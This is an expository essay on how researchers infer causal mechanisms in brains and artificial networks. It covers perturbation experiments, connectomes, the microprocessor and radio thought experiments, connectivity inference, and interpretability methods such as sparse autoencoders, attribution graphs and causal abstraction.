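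Causal relations in a brain persist in the same way. Suppose two neurons, A and B, have a correlation of 0.8. Measured in standard deviations from its average, B's activity averages 1.6 whenever A's is 2, and A's averages 1.6 whenever B's is 2. Perhaps A drives B, B drives A, or a third neuron drives both. If the relations are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, all three arrangements produce exactly the same pattern of paired measurements, however many there are. They differ when an experimenter takes control of a neuron:

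| Arrangement | Average of B when the experimenter sets A to 2 | Average of A when the experimenter sets B to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 1.6 | 0 |
| B drives A | 0 | 1.6 |
| A third neuron drives both | 0 | 0 |

When the experimenter sets A's activity, this overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves the rest of the circuit alone. If A drives B, the connection between them is intact, so B still averages 1.6. If a third neuron drives both, it no longer affects A, and the correlation disappears. A causal relation still holds when an experimenter sets the cause because it does not depend on how the cause got its value.

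Scientists can sometimes infer causes from observations alone if they make further assumptions. For instance, if neuron A always fires just before neuron B, B is unlikely to be driving A. But a third neuron could be driving both and reaching A sooner. Models trained only on recordings, including digital twins, have the same difficulty.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues fitted recurrent networks to neural recordings, then tested how well the networks predicted the effects of using light to switch some of the neurons on or off (*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*). Generic networks, the kind neuroscientists mostly use for this purpose, predicted these trials poorly. Some biologically informed changes, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions. Models of gene activity have a similar weakness. According to Posner and colleagues,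 large networks trained on measurements from single cells do not yet predict the effects of perturbing genes any better than simpler methods.

The problem is worse when the measurements are coarse. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) review models that link the receptors on neurons to whole-brain signals, such as those of sleep and anaesthesia. They warn that a model can match these signals without identifying a unique molecular cause. They would judge such a model partly by which interventions it can represent. For example, a model that merges two kinds of receptor into one number can't predict the effect of a drug that blocks only one of them.

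### Perturbing the parts

Each perturbation rules out the candidate mechanisms that predict its result wrongly, as silencing unit 2 rules out one of the two systems. Researchers can also use perturbations to build a model. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* describes a network that uses what a male fruit fly sees to predict how he courts a female. The researchers silenced different types of visual neuron in male flies and recorded how the flies' courtship changed. They gave the network one unit for each neuron type and used what they call knockout training, in which they switched off a unit when training on data from flies whose matching neuron type was silenced.

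The network learned only from behaviour, yet its units' responses largely matched recordings from five types of neuron in flies viewing artificial stimuli. Training on normal flies alone would have left the units interchangeable, since nothing would have tied a particular unit to a particular type of neuron.

Perturbations may also show whether a network of grid cells computes the animal's position itself or only sharpens a pattern it receives from elsewhere. The connections among the grid cells may look alike in both cases. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation* proposes to distinguish the two by perturbing the whole network at once and recording from a few cells.

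### Comparing animals

Differences between animals can partly replace an experiment. Suppose that in a second animal, the input to unit 2 is half as strong and everything else is the same. System 1 would respond to a pulse with 1.5 and then 1.15, and system 2 with 2 and then 1.6. Recording the animal's output would show which system it has. The comparison is less clear if the animals differ in several properties, because one difference may hide the effect of another.

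Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, studied the circuit that controls a leech's heartbeat. For each of six leeches, they had recordings of the motor neurons' spikes and of the neurons that send them signals, and measurements of the synapses between the two groups. They concluded that each animal's rhythm comes mainly from the strengths of its synapses, and that the neurons' own properties need not differ between leeches. A model of this circuit can therefore use one set of neuron properties for all six animals, which leaves much less room to adjust the model to fit the data.

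### What a wiring diagram settles

A wiring diagram, or connectome, would distinguish systems 1 and 2 at once, since only system 2 has a connection from unit 2 to unit 1. But it would not distinguish system 2 from a third system:

w₁ ← 0.5w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 2u

w₂ ← 0.9w₂ + u

y = w₁

System 3 has the same connection as system 2 and gives the same output for every input, including 2, 1.4 and 1.06 after a pulse. Yet unit 2 excites unit 1 in system 3 and inhibits it in system 2, and the units lose their activity at different rates in the two systems. A diagram that shows only which units connect can't reveal these differences. Recording unit 2 can, because its activity after a pulse is 1, 0.5, 0.25 in system 2 and 1, 0.9, 0.81 in system 3.

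In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) investigated how much we can learn about a real circuit from its wiring. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fruit fly's brain that first processes signals from the eyes. They knew which neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has and whether it excites or inhibits, but not how fast each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. Neurons of the same type shared these unknown properties in the model, so a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections had only 734 free parameters.

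The team set the parameters by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without any recordings of neurons. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. Together, the versions predicted the right preference for all 32 cell types in which it is known. They also correctly predicted that two groups of cells, T4 and T5, detect moving bright and dark edges. Some predictions were wrong, including the response to brief flashes in a cell type called Tm4.

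Accurate predictions required both the detailed wiring and the training. Versions with the correct wiring but random parameters correctly predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but were poor at predicting which direction of edge motion excited a cell. Versions trained on the task but given only the connections between cell types, not between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly.

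Even so, the wiring and the task together left more than one possible mechanism. The T4c cell prefers upward motion in real flies, but it did so in only one group of the 50 versions of the model. In a second group it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 in the first group and 5.316 in the second, a difference of less than half a percent. The second group also reversed the responses of two cell types that inhibit T4c, with the one that should respond to light responding to dark, and vice versa. A researcher who measured T4c's preferred direction could therefore also infer which version of those two cell types was right.

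Lappalainen and colleagues think wiring is most informative when each neuron connects to few others, because that leaves fewer unknown strengths to guess. They tested this with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring but not the strengths of its connections, trained the copy on the same task and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when units had 10 percent of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80 percent. If the copy also started with rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases. Their fly model lies somewhere between having no estimates of the strengths and having rough ones, since counting synapses gives only relative strengths. The model leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

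In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of how many recordings are needed to determine what a connectome does not specify. They gave one simulated network the exact wiring of another, but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They then adjusted those properties until the first network matched recordings from a few neurons in the second. The first network could then predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but it failed to do so when they withheld the wiring.

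The number of recordings required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, or how many independent ways it varies, and not on the size of the network. The activity of a fly's compass, for example, varies mainly with one angle, so recording a few well-chosen neurons should be enough. The theory can also estimate which neurons to record first. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested it on simulations built from real wiring diagrams of two circuits, the adult fly's compass and a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae. In these simulations, they knew the wiring exactly and the model neurons followed the right equations, so real brains will probably need more recordings.

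Even with a wiring diagram, recordings can mislead if neurons outside the diagram influence the ones under study. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the wiring to guide perturbations instead, to estimate the "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron affects the others. With enough data, this method gives the correct strengths even if unrecorded neurons influence both neurons in a pair. The paper's analysis of the fly's wiring also suggests that much of the brain's activity comes from small groups of neurons, with each group having little effect on the others. If that is right, researchers could perturb and map one group at a time.

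## Whether standard analyses recover a mechanism that is already known

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar could check their method because they had built the circuits they tested it on. Neuroscientists can check any analysis this way on a system whose ground truth, or real mechanism, they know independently of the analysis. If the analysis gives a misleading picture of that system, a similar picture of a brain is weak evidence. Success on the test system is less conclusive, because a brain may violate assumptions that the test system satisfied.

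### The broken radio

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, followed the advice of a high school mathematics teacher who recommended trying an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, a field that published about 10,000 papers a year, and worried that biologists understood the process less as they learned more facts about it. The problem Lazebnik chose was a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway.

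Lazebnik imagined biologists buying many working radios, sorting the parts by shape and colour, and removing them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, evidently the aerial, which the biologists name the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then finds that some radios play without it but need a graphite object instead, and a third researcher discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs.

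All these findings are correct and would help biologists replace a burnt-out part, but not repair a radio that was silent because its adjustable parts were set wrongly. Those parts look normal and have normal connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could repair such a radio because a circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the key quantities for each part. The essay was a satire, though, and no biologists took a radio apart for it.

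### Jonas and Kording's microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real test on a more complicated device, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on this wiring diagram could run video games while recording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

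Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they ran the first ten seconds of each and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

The first analysis used the chip's wiring. A program sorted the transistors around three registers, which are small stores for numbers, into groups according to what each transistor connects to. One group contained transistors that hold their state between ticks of the chip's clock. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the movement of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. The analysis partly succeeded, because the groups match real roles. But a neuroscientist would probably have called them cell types, even though the chip has only one physical type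 of transistor. The groups also don't show what the circuit computes.

Next came lesions. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

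The chip has no game-specific parts such as "Donkey Kong transistors", although the 186 transistors that only one game needed might look like them. Suppose lesioning one transistor stops the adder from carrying a 1 into its highest binary digit, which is worth 128. The chip still calculates 20 + 30 = 50 correctly, but 100 + 50 comes out as 22 instead of 150. A game that needs the second sum to start will fail while a game that needs only the first will run, even though the transistor carries a digit in any program that adds numbers.

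To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as a V1 neuron responds to a particular orientation. Yet none of the five transistors they presented is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the chip's activity and the picture change from one stage of a game to the next.

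They then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently, but the patterns across all 64 were very different from those of independent units. A single exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, can show the same combination. If the inputs are random and independent, the output is uncorrelated with either of them. But the three signals are never all 1 at once, whereas three independent signals would be all 1 an eighth of the time. Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs of real neurons and strong ones across groups, and often hope to learn from them how neurons interact. Transistors produce similar statistics even though they interact in a very simple way.

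An electrode in the brain can also pick up the combined activity of many nearby cells, called the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of transistors in several regions of the chip. The averages had different rhythms in different regions, and their strength fell with frequency in roughly the way it does in brains. These rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation, though some neuroscientists think similar rhythms in the brain reveal how its regions communicate.

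A Granger causality analysis of the same averages tested whether one signal could be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past than from its own past alone. The analysis correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

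Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors in Space Invaders to six components, using a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. If X is a table of each transistor's activity at each moment, the method looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that:

X ≈ WH

H contains six patterns of activity over time, and W contains how closely each transistor follows each pattern. One pattern matched the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. The chip does depend on these signals, but they show when it takes a step, not what the step is for. Jonas and Kording could name the patterns because they had a list of 25 signals whose purpose they knew, which no neuroscientist has. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable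 results.

### What an engineer knows about the chip

An engineer would describe the processor as a machine that repeats a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, for instance by adding two numbers and storing the result. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, made of adders for single binary digits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. At each level, the engineer can work out the output from the input. An adder for one digit takes in two digits, a and b, and a carry, c, from the digit to the right, and follows two rules:

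sum digit = 1 if one or all three of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

An engineer who has these rules and a game's code can predict which sums will come out wrong if the carry is broken, even in an untested game. The lesion results cover only the three games that Jonas and Kording ran. None of their analyses recovered the cycle, the hierarchy of parts or the rules.

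### Objections to the study

When Jonas presented the study at a workshop, some of the audience were delighted and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski, who has argued for recording whole populations of neurons, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have backup circuits, respond differently on different occasions and rewire themselves as they learn. Sejnowski said that in a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program.

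Jonas and Kording answer that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has no randomness, far fewer modules and only one type of transistor, and researchers can experiment on every part. This is a good reply to the points about variability and backup circuits, but a weaker one to the point about software. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor, so lesions to the processor were unlikely to reveal what distinguishes the games. A brain stores what it has learned in its own connections, so a lesion that removes one ability may be more informative in a brain. The results on tuning and rhythms are harder to dismiss, because they show that a system can produce these patterns for reasons unrelated to the function a researcher would infer from them.

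The choice of behaviours also limits the study. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They used games anyway because neuroscientists can't make a brain do one operation at a time. Krakauer and colleagues would probably say this is why careful behavioural experiments should come first.

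Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, objects that the study left out direct stimulation. An experimenter who sets the inputs of one transistor and watches its output soon learns how it works, and can then move up to gates and larger circuits. A gate with two inputs has only four input combinations. An adder for two eight-bit numbers has 16 inputs and 65,536 combinations, which is still manageable in a simulator. But the experimenter has to know which transistors make up the adder, because trying every combination of 100 inputs would take more than 10³⁰ trials. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether they form a hierarchy.

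Critics also complain that the methods were never meant to work without a hypothesis. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording mostly agree. They describe their use of the methods as naive, say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and expect that the right guess about its structure would have been fairly easy to test. Research on the fly's compass supports that expectation, since researchers who already had the ring attractor model could test it with imaging and stimulation.

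But Jonas and Kording doubt that guessing will work for the whole brain unless the brain is simple. Their study is strong evidence against expecting these analyses to produce an explanation on their own, but it does not show that starting with a model would have worked better. Testing that would require giving the chip to scientists who don't already know what an adder is.

### Connections inferred from activity

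Errors like those of Granger causality on the chip also occur with other methods of inferring connections. Because wiring diagrams are expensive, neuroscientists often try to infer connections between neurons from recordings of their activity. In 2020, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete tested such methods on simulated circuits with known connections and found that even sophisticated methods infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but not connected. More data don't correct this bias, and Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that it remains even with access to every neuron in the network.

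Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes how Das and Fiete simulated a ring of neurons, as in models of the fly's compass. They kept the pattern of connections fixed and varied their overall strength from weak, as in a sensory circuit, to strong, as in a circuit that holds a memory. The error in the inferred connectivity was worst when the connections were strong.

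This may be because indirect effects fade quickly only when connections are weak. If each connection passes on 10 percent of a change in activity, a path through two connections passes on 1 percent, so the direct connections stand out. If each passes on 90 percent, a two-step path passes on 81 percent, and two neurons connected only through a third look almost as closely linked as two connected directly.

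A good method should be able to attribute such a correlation to the neurons in between, but this requires a correct model of how neurons respond. Suppose neuron A drives both B and C, and each fires at the square of A's rate. When A's rate is 1, 2 and 3, B and C both fire at 1, 4 and 9. A method that assumes linear neurons would fit

C = aA + bB

and find a perfect solution with a = 0 and b = 1. It would conclude that B drives C and A does not, which is the reverse of the truth, and more recordings of the same kind would only confirm the mistake. Some mismatch between the statistical model and the real neurons is inevitable, according to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020).

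Das and Fiete's remedy is to suppress the circuit briefly with a simple input and record its activity just afterwards, before it returns to its usual patterns. They say that with enough of these recordings, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings. This is an intervention, but an easier one than controlling neurons individually.

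Inference can work well in other circuits. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* describes a simulated network of 1,000 randomly connected neurons in which, under ideal conditions, the method misclassified less than 1 percent of connections. More recently, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, worked out how to separate direct connections from longer paths. They proved that in large networks, the correlation between the fastest fluctuations of two neurons, i and j, is approximately:

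Cᵢⱼ ≈ VᵢⱼCⱼⱼ + CᵢᵢVⱼᵢ*

Vᵢⱼ is the direct effect of neuron j on neuron i, Vⱼᵢ is the effect in the other direction, and Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ describe each neuron's own fluctuations. The star marks a complex conjugate, which reverses the timing of the effect. No other neuron appears in the formula because each connection smooths out fast fluctuations, so a path through two connections smooths them twice. In a common model of spiking neurons, a tenfold increase in frequency weakens a direct effect about 32-fold and a two-step effect 1,000-fold.

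Wakhloo and Mizera simulated 1,000 neurons, recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours and reconstructed connections from the correlations. But their proof assumes the network as a whole stays in a steady state, without the collective patterns that a ring attractor produces. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kind of circuit in which Das and Fiete found the largest errors. Wakhloo and Mizera suspect the method will still work if the collective patterns change slowly enough.

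*Inferring effective neuronal circuits via network flux counting* introduces another new method, for strongly coupled circuits, where regression and Granger causality often give unreliable estimates. So far it has a proof of principle on 100 simulated neurons. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that common methods for separating a neuron's response to a stimulus from the influence of other neurons are typically biased too. Choosing which influences to include before estimating their strengths reduces the bias.

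### Artificial networks as a test bed

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing neuroscience's methods on trained networks instead of chips. Experimenters can record and change every part of either system, but a network's units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, and the network learns its task instead of following an engineer's design. Using trained networks answers part of Sejnowski's objection, because they store what they have learned in their connections.

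Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. She would judge analyses by further experiments instead of a known answer, and she grades their results on four levels. The lowest level is for results that nobody can interpret, and the second is for results that offer some intuition but are too vague to act on. Results at the third level suggest a specific experiment, and at the top level that experiment turns out as predicted.

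In Lindsay's example, a network identifies handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. A researcher applies demixed principal component analysis, which tries to separate the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If it succeeds, the researcher removes the noise patterns. This should make the network identify digits more accurately, and the analysis earns the top grade if it does. This would be a weaker check than comparing the analysis's results with a known mechanism, since the analysis could find the noise patterns correctly and still miss how the network recognises a digit.

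Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, including failures. Analyses of oscillations or random variation between trials would be hard to test on most artificial networks, which have neither unless someone adds them.

Studies of artificial networks had already cast doubt on neuroscientists' long-standing practice of treating sharp tuning as a sign that a neuron is important for a task. Lindsay reports that in several networks, strong tuning in single units mattered little for performance or was even associated with worse performance.

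Most recent tests still use systems whose mechanism is already known, as do tests of interpretability methods on networks with known circuits. Lueckmann and colleagues report that, in the simulated zebrafish described earlier, giving the program search the wiring diagram reduced the error in the connections more than 30-fold.

Other researchers substitute a known network for the brain and test whether the usual comparisons can identify it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of these comparisons, measures whether two networks treat the same images as similar. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* reports that CKA ranked the true network first when it was among the candidates. When it was not, CKA was poor at telling whether the true network was a convolutional network or a transformer. Regression, the method Brain-Score uses, identified most of the true networks but not all.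 Researchers who study real brains always face the harder case, because the brain is never among their candidate models.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) had a more encouraging result. Its method allows a network's activity to be adjusted only as much as needed to match one animal's responses to another's. In simulated networks, mice and people, predictions were still accurate under this restriction, which also made the comparison good at distinguishing mechanisms, down to details such as the nonlinear function that units apply to their inputs.

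The test systems also need checking. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* argues that the artificial datasets commonly used to validate models of neural dynamics lack basic features of neural computation, so a method that passes on them may still fail on a brain. The toolkit provides datasets from simulated systems that perform computations, and measures of how accurately a model recovers their dynamics.

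Some researchers have also applied neuroscience's methods to large networks whose mechanism is unknown. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) applies three of them to Wang and colleagues' model of the mouse visual cortex. A test in Lindsay's sense would require using the results to predict the effect of a change inside the model, then making that change.

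## How data-led and hypothesis-led methods open a trained network

Experiments on a trained network avoid most of the practical problems of experiments on a brain. Researchers can record every unit at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. A network with the same weights and input always does the same arithmetic, so researchers can also repeat an experiment exactly, which they cannot do with a mouse. They can load a fresh copy of the network if a lesion ruins it.

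Training is just as open to inspection. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that engineers specify the whole procedure and can record every weight at every step. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than missing information.

A neuron's activity is hard to interpret when the neuron responds to several unrelated things, and interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a well-known image network, one neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own pattern of activity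 across many neurons. The overlap between patterns does little harm if only a few properties are present at once, and many properties, such as Korean text or web requests, are absent from most inputs.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscience had already made this shift. Physiologists first hoped that single cells tuned to faces or oriented bars would explain how the brain represents objects, then turned to information that many cells carry jointly. Researchers who study vision networks have made much the same shift.

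Some interpretability researchers use a learning method to find patterns in a network's activity, while others start by guessing an algorithm and then test whether the network uses it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) instead separates methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene on it. The two divisions don't quite match, because both groups of researchers intervene.

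### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activity of the original network as a sum of a few features. The researcher runs a large amount of text through the original network and saves the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers x for each token (a word or piece of a word). An encoder turns x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximate copy x̂:

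f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₀f + b₁

Here Wₑ and W₀ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W₀ is the pattern of activity that belongs to one feature, known as its direction. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average of:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight.

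Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three properties, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activity (−1, 1.73) is twice the middle direction, so f = (0, 2, 0) reproduces it. But the three directions add up to zero, so f = (1, 3, 1) and f = (5, 7, 5) reproduce it equally well, and the data alone cannot identify the features. The penalty favors (0, 2, 0) because its strengths add up to 2, while those of the other two add up to 5 and 17. This is the correct choice if the network really uses only a few features at a time.

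*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without switching off any features, by halving all the strengths and doubling the length of all the directions.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activity and mainly studied a set of 4,096 features. Some features were active for DNA sequences, others for legal language, Hebrew text or statements about nutrition. Anthropic reported that a person who scored features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

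A feature comes out of training as a list of numbers without a label. To label it, a researcher collects the passages in which it is most active and looks for what they share. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The researcher can check a label by giving it to a language model and asking the model to predict where the feature will be active in other text.

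Researchers can also test a label by raising or lowering the feature and seeing whether the network's output changes as the label implies. If raising a feature that is active for Hebrew text makes the network produce Hebrew, that is separate evidence for the label, because the autoencoder was trained only to copy activity, without using that activity's effects on the output. Researchers can then watch for the feature while the network is in use, or turn it up to steer the network.

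In terms of the neuroscience dispute, sparse autoencoders are a data-driven method. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasises that they need only unlabelled activity. Barez and colleagues recommend them for finding out which features exist, and recommend more direct methods when a researcher already has a concept in mind. But sparse autoencoders also depend on an old theory about brains. Neuroscientists had proposed that the brain represents a scene with a few active signals out of many. When researchers decomposed photographs on that principle, the results resembled the patterns that V1 cells respond to most strongly. Like convolutional networks, sparse autoencoders work partly because their designers built in a good assumption.

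### Attribution graphs

A list of features, like a catalogue of cell types, leaves out how the parts interact. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs to trace how features combine to produce a single output.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what each layer of neurons will output instead of copying the activity it receives. A feature can also contribute to later layers. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths in the first three layers, the predicted output of the third is:

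ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

W₁₃ contains the weights from features in layer 1 to the output of layer 3, and so on.

The predictions are imperfect. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the errors back in as separate "error nodes", so that the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original. They also hold fixed the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one. Every remaining influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

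influence = activity of the sending feature × weight of the connection

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature. The sum of all such contributions determines whether "say Austin" becomes active. Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections, so a program removes the ones that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

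Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. In one case, they prompted it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly produced "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

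The team calculated the graph, read the passages that activated each feature and grouped features with similar meanings. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" promoted a group they labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both led to "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model appeared to use both this shortcut and the two-step route through Texas.

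These findings described the substitute model, so the team then intervened on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals.

Next, the experimenters ran a similar sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the inserted state.

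A graph can also show researchers that their hypothesis was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although the team had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. This case fits well with Kording and colleagues' argument that scientists will fail to think of the right hypothesis.

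Work with attribution graphs resembles neuroscience projects that map a circuit first and then choose which cells to perturb. Learning methods supply the parts and connections, and people use them to form a hypothesis that an intervention can refute. The original graphs did not show why attention moved information from one token to another, but a July 2025 follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added a way to trace this.

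### Causal abstraction

A hypothesis-led researcher starts with an algorithm. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe three steps: write the algorithm as a causal model, propose which part of the network holds each variable, and test the proposal with interchange interventions, which move activity from one run of the network to another.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that one site inside it holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 7) and saves the activity at that site. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), where the answer should be 6, but replaces the site's activity with the saved version. If the hypothesis is right, the site now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the 3 from the current input and outputs 12. If the site instead holds the sum of the last two numbers,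 it now holds 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the 1 and outputs 13.

The choice of numbers matters, as the outputs for three possible sources of the inserted activity show:

| Source of the inserted activity | Site holds first + second | Site holds second + third | Site holds first + third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| (2, 4, 7) | 9 | 12 | 11 |

The example Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate the method, (4, 5, 6), cannot distinguish between these hypotheses, but their full test can because it requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs.

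Interchange interventions provide stronger evidence than probes. A probe might read the sum of the first two numbers from a site even if nothing later in the network uses that sum. Swapping the activity there would then leave the answer at 6, and the hypothesis would fail. Geiger and colleagues prove that probes can mislead like this, using a simple network built so that the information has no effect.

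They also tried the method on a harder task, judging how two sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not" are logically related. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88 percent of the test questions right, and an older type of recurrent network got 46 percent. The interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the logical steps that define the right answers, but revealed no sign of those steps in the recurrent network.

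Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model they had trained further until it added perfectly. A variable in a network this size is seldom confined to particular neurons, so they used a learning method to find the combination of neurons for which swapping activity best produced the outputs a hypothesis predicted. The score was the share of swaps that gave the predicted output.

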